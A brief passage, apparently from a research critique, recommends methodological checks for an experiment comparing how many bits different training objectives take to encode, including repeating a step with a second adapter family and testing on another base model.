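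The equal training error in step 4 matters because the medical-advice comparison lacked it. The files would still give only upper limits, so the researchers should repeat step 3 with a second, unrelated family of adapters and discard any pair whose order changes. They should also repeat the whole experiment on another base model, since which objective takes fewer bits to encode may depend on the model.
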